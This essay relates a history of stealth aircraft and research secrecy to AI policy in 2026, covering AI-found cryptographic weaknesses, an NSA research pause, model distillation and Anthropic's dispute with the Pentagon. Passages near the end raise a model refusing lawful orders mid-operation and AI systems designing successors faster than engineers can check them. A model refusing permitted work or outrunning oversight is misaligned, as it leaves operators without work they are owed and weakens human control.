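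The panel accepted that the Soviets were acquiring important American technology, but found that they got most of it through equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. Nobody could show the panel a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a serious loss. Controls on publication would therefore have closed only a minor leak, and they would have badly hurt research, since researchers who can't read each other's work repeat mistakes and good students choose other fields. The panel's alternative was "security by accomplishment", in which the country would stay safe by inventing faster than its rivals could copy.

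The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions. First, it had to be developing quickly, with a short path from science to use. Second, it had to have direct military applications, or have both civilian and military uses and involve production techniques. Third, its transfer had to give the Soviets a significant advantage soon. Fourth, the United States had to be the only source, or share the technology only with friendly countries whose controls were as good. Aerodynamics did not meet the conditions because the field was mature and moved slowly. For some research that met all four, the panel preferred written agreements to classification. These would give the government 60 days to request changes to a paper but no power to order them.

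Stealth fits this scheme well. Radar scattering theory in the 1960s was slow, general and partly foreign, so the panel would have left it open. By 1977 the theory had become the design of a particular aircraft that only Americans knew how to build, and strict secrecy made sense. The panel also thought that the most important fact about a technology was probably its existence, because a rival who knows something is possible can start work on it with confidence. Stealth is a partial exception, since the Soviets knew about it by 1975 and still did not field a stealth aircraft. The panel's other point, that practical know-how deserves more protection than published science, explains the case better.

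These ideas had already been tested in cryptography, the mathematics of protecting messages and data. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the report, describes the conflict between cryptography researchers and the NSA in the late 1970s. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting alone, warned an engineering society that presenting certain papers might break arms export law. The next year the patent office barred George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, from discussing an encryption device he had invented, under threat of a fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons, and after protests it withdrew the order within months.

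A group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then worked out a compromise. Researchers could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might become public before the agency finished reading it.

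Wallerstein thought the arrangement worked for three reasons. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject and used it every day. Papers that would cause trouble were rare. Few other fields had these features, and the panel doubted that the model would work elsewhere.

### The blockbuster arrives

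In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two results that its Claude models had found. One weakened a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other concerned a simplified version of a standard cipher. Neither system was in use, so no one had to change any software. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), each result cost about $100,000 in computing, and the company shared advance copies with the government. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in encryption that people relied on.

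By December that had happened. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and not published their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA urged a faster move to those standards, and both companies now plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027.

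The NSA also asked the companies to pause this line of research, and accounts differ on which ones did. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said that Google's work had effectively stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published the same day, confirms the request but says it is "unclear if all did." The joint statement doesn't mention a pause and defends testing models for these abilities. The New York Times described a request to confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), so a company that complied might reasonably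 say either that it had paused or that it hadn't.

The NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and a first look at any significant finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the government is right to make such decisions about encryption. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway.

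Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and cooperation with security agencies but opposes slowing the research itself, a distinction missing from the NSA's request (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust an encryption system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If American researchers stop trying, the weaknesses remain, and someone else may find them first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that.

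The value of a pause depends on how a rival would get the knowledge. If Chinese researchers would find the same weaknesses themselves, a pause in America mainly delays the defenders. But intelligence officials also fear, according to VandeHei, that China could steal the American work. China can't steal research that no one has done, so in that case there is some case for a short pause while companies replace vulnerable systems. The length of the pause matters a great deal. One of the Reuters sources said it had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Those estimates concern AI in general and may not hold for cryptography, but they leave little margin for the panel's plan of staying safe by staying ahead.

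The NSA's competence has lasted best of Wallerstein's three features. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. It also still has the conflict of interest it had in 1982, because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. In Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026), Soghoian complains that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots."

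The field is still small and close-knit only in the sense that a few companies own the most capable models, so the NSA can reach the main players with a few phone calls. But more than a few dozen people can now look for weaknesses. The Anthropic researcher who worked on the signature scheme was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, and anyone with a good enough model could try the same. Troublesome findings are also less rare, now that two companies have independently found weaknesses in encryption that people use.

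The panel's four conditions lead to a similar conclusion. AI-assisted code-breaking moves fast, has obvious intelligence uses and could help an adversary soon. It probably fails the fourth condition because, in the words of the Anthropic and OpenAI statement, "American labs are not the only research labs." The panel wrote its conditions for universities, and a company holding a working attack on common encryption is a stronger case for secrecy than anything the panel considered. Strict secrecy for those particular findings would fit its advice. Requiring clearances for everyone who studies the subject with AI would restrict far more work, and the 1982 system never required them. It reviewed papers after researchers had written them.

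The pause also raises Collier's problem in a new form. The reporting duties that came out of the B-2 apply to secret government programs, which have budgets that Congress can ask about. The eight members of Congress who knew about stealth had spending to approve, but a private request to a company has no budget. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models. He likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he praises it as smart and proactive.

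## Which of the lessons hold for AI?

Westwick says little about AI. He lists it among emerging technologies such as quantum computing, lasers and genomics. He observes that AI has commercial uses and often comes from private companies, but that it grew out of military research going back fifty years. He also thinks it depends less on precision manufacturing than very fast missiles do. He doesn't discuss whether AI systems are safe.

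Some strategists call the technologies on Westwick's list a "third offset", after nuclear weapons (the first) and stealth with precision weapons (the second). Westwick doubts that the label fits, because it was unclear who the adversary was, what advantage it had and how the new technologies would cancel that advantage. The adversary is now clearly China, which Westwick himself names a page later. The Pentagon has since identified China's advantage as its larger numbers. In 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to counter those numbers with thousands of cheap autonomous systems. It is still unclear how AI would give the United States a lasting edge, since China also builds good AI, whereas the Soviet Union never fielded a stealth aircraft.

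### Who pays, and when

Westwick doubts that companies answerable to shareholders will pay for a technology that is decades away. AI seems to be a counterexample. In *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), the Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares. That is comparable to the cost of the whole B-2 program, which was about $45 billion over roughly twenty years, because prices have more than doubled since the government spent most of that money.

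But those investors bought into a company that already had paying customers. Public money had supported much of the earlier work. In the 1950s the US Navy's research office funded the perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strength of many simple connections). DARPA supported AI laboratories at American universities from the 1960s. Neural networks later fell out of favour, and in 2004 CIFAR, a government-supported Canadian research institute, began backing a small group of scientists who still believed in them.

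Private research mattered too. In 2017 Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the kind of corporate laboratory that Westwick thinks is in decline. But neural networks were already useful in Google's products by then. A narrower version of his claim therefore holds, that private capital tends to arrive once a technology works and can then outspend any government research office.

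The same history supports Westwick's lesson about established disciplines. Computer vision specialists long preferred to design by hand the features a program should look for in a picture. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a neural network in ImageNet, an academic contest in naming the objects in photographs. The network's five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, and most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. Lockheed's managers had overcome similar resistance by putting radar experts in charge, whereas in computer vision an open contest with a fixed measure was enough.

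### Hard to build, easy to copy

Software needs no machinists, but advanced AI runs on chips that very few factories can make. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A newcomer can learn the physics from textbooks, but the practical skill of getting hundreds of production steps right takes years to acquire, as it did with radar-absorbing materials.

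The research group Epoch AI examined one result of this in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). It estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, since China could spread its chips over more sites, but the chip shortage affects the whole country.

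The shop-floor lesson therefore fits AI better than Westwick expected, though not in every detail. He worries that moving factories abroad separates design from production, but Nvidia designs its chips in California, TSMC makes them across the Pacific, and the results are excellent. This also means that much of the skill behind the American lead is in Taiwan, which China claims.

AI models are much easier to copy than chips. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run it. Some developers publish their weights, and the best of these open-weight models are Chinese. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, according to a report by two House committee chairmen that The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Such models are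 cheap and easy to customize.

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, the developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Washington has an interest in emphasizing distillation, and the developers have an interest in playing it down.

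Distillation has no close parallel in stealth, because nobody could build an F-117 by watching one fly. Gilli and Gilli's argument about copying holds well for AI chips but poorly for AI models.

American engineers can also learn from China by studying its published models, much as Northrop's engineers studied Ufimtsev's papers. The House chairmen want to bar those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which is compatible with Westwick's advice to learn from abroad. Northrop could check the equations it took, and it used them to build its own aircraft, whereas a company that puts a Chinese model into its product depends on something that nobody can yet fully inspect.

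### From Project Maven to a blacklist

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from military drones. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and Google let the contract expire. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web, and the data company Palantir took over the work. Westwick cites the episode as a sign that Silicon Valley and the military had become strangers, and says both had something to learn.

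Many of the companies have since learned to work with the military. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Google's agreement permits use for "any lawful government purpose" (The Next Web, *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). Around a thousand employees signed a letter of protest, but management did not give way. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff have lost influence because layoffs have weakened their bargaining position, Google has shut down many internal mailing lists, and the company can point to competitors that accepted similar terms.

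The objections haven't disappeared. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google's AI division over its military contracts. Google also pulled out of a Pentagon drone-swarm program in February. It cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed show the decision followed an internal ethics review.

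Maven grew from a tool for studying video into one for choosing targets. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. GAO could check the F-117's claimed hits against the wing's own records, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab.

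Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

The Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out before the war began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, in the first week of the war, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant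 supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In September the department was still moving its classified work to other models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

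Two courts have reached opposite results under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

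The unfamiliarity Westwick describes doesn't explain this quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic was already a supplier, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract records that show close ties between the military and four AI companies, including Anthropic. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was the undersecretary for research and engineering, the post from which William Perry had promoted stealth. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that the emails between Michael and Amodei concern surveillance and AI-powered weapons. Michael and Amodei disagreed about who should decide how the military uses the model.

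That question hardly arose with stealth. Lockheed delivered an aircraft, and the Air Force chose where to fly it. An AI company can write limits into its contract and also build them into the model. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. A commander has good reason to worry about a tool that might refuse an order halfway through an operation.

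Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. That is a technical judgment, and Westwick admires the stealth program for its respect for the contractor's technical judgment. His lesson implies that the Pentagon should take the warning seriously, but it doesn't settle who should prevail if the Pentagon listens and still disagrees.

Other suppliers accepted weaker terms. Google's agreement says its models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, interprets the contract as requiring Google to remove safeguards that block a lawful use. OpenAI's contract seemed to give a firmer guarantee against some domestic surveillance, but the company had published only part of the contract.

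### A contest without an organiser

Having agreements with several companies made it easier for the Pentagon to replace Claude, and to that extent Westwick's case for paying more than one supplier holds. But AI companies compete under very different conditions from Lockheed and Northrop. DARPA and the Air Force could design the stealth contest because nobody else was buying stealth aircraft. AI companies compete for customers all over the world, and no official set their goals.

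The difference affects what competition produces. Lockheed and Northrop designed quite different aircraft, whereas the leading AI companies have mostly refined the same basic design, the transformer, and raced to release stronger versions of it. Competition among them has produced more speed than the variety that Westwick values.

Some of the competitors now want rules to slow them down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported a September call for a slowdown.

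David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests, for example by keeping out newcomers. The charge is somewhat plausible for compulsory assessments and testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one. It fits the waiting period poorly, because waiting would hold back the leaders and give others time to catch up. A rule may also be needed even if it benefits the company that asks for it.

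The history of stealth gives almost no guidance on how fast to develop AI. AI systems might help design their successors faster than engineers can check them. Stealth engineers did not face this problem, because the F-117 did not help design the B-2. Westwick's lessons are about getting a technology sooner, and he treats delay only as a drawback.

### A weapon or an engine?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz raised a more basic difficulty three years before the brief. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that improves many different activities, more like electricity or the combustion engine than any weapon. If commercial demand drives its development, it will spread quickly and the first country to have it won't keep a military lead for long. The advantage will then go to armed forces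 that reorganise to use it well. If the important military uses need specialised work with no civilian market, the leader can stay ahead longer, as the United States did with stealth.

Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, tests a related idea on past industrial revolutions. He finds that wide adoption of general-purpose technologies matters more to a country's rise than dominance of the newest industries, which many scholars see as the cause. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine-based production through more of its economy. By this argument, a government should worry less about who builds the best AI model and more about how many people can use a good one.

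Westwick explains how to produce a breakthrough. That was most of the task for stealth, since the United States got its advantage from only 59 production F-117s and 21 B-2s. If Ding is right, most of the work with AI comes after the invention, and the brief covers little of that work. This gap weakens the brief more than the differences between aircraft and software do.

Westwick knew of a version of the objection and cites a 2019 article by the technology writer Justin Sherman on how Cold War analogies warp policy. Boing Boing's *Information security and warfare metaphors* (2019) gives Sherman's reasons: AI could not kill like a nuclear weapon, American and Chinese research was closely connected, and people could easily share AI tools online. Sherman feared that arms-race language would lead to "overly combative policies on emerging tech", as quoted by Coda Story. Westwick replies that he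 is not making "simplistic analogies". He compares the conditions under which technologies emerge and does not claim that the technologies are alike.

The reply works for several of his lessons. Patient public funding, friction between disciplines, skilled production and ideas from abroad all mattered in the history of AI, and none of them requires AI to be a weapon. The reply works much less well for competition, program managers and cooperation with industry. Those conditions existed because stealth had no civilian use and therefore only one customer, so Westwick can't compare them with conditions in AI without also comparing the technologies.

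Westwick partly anticipates this too, arguing that the line between military and commercial companies was never sharp. Lockheed was building an airliner, the L-1011, while it developed stealth. But the airliner and the F-117 were separate products. A company can sell the same AI model to a law firm and to a targeting unit, so a dispute over one use affects the other. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.
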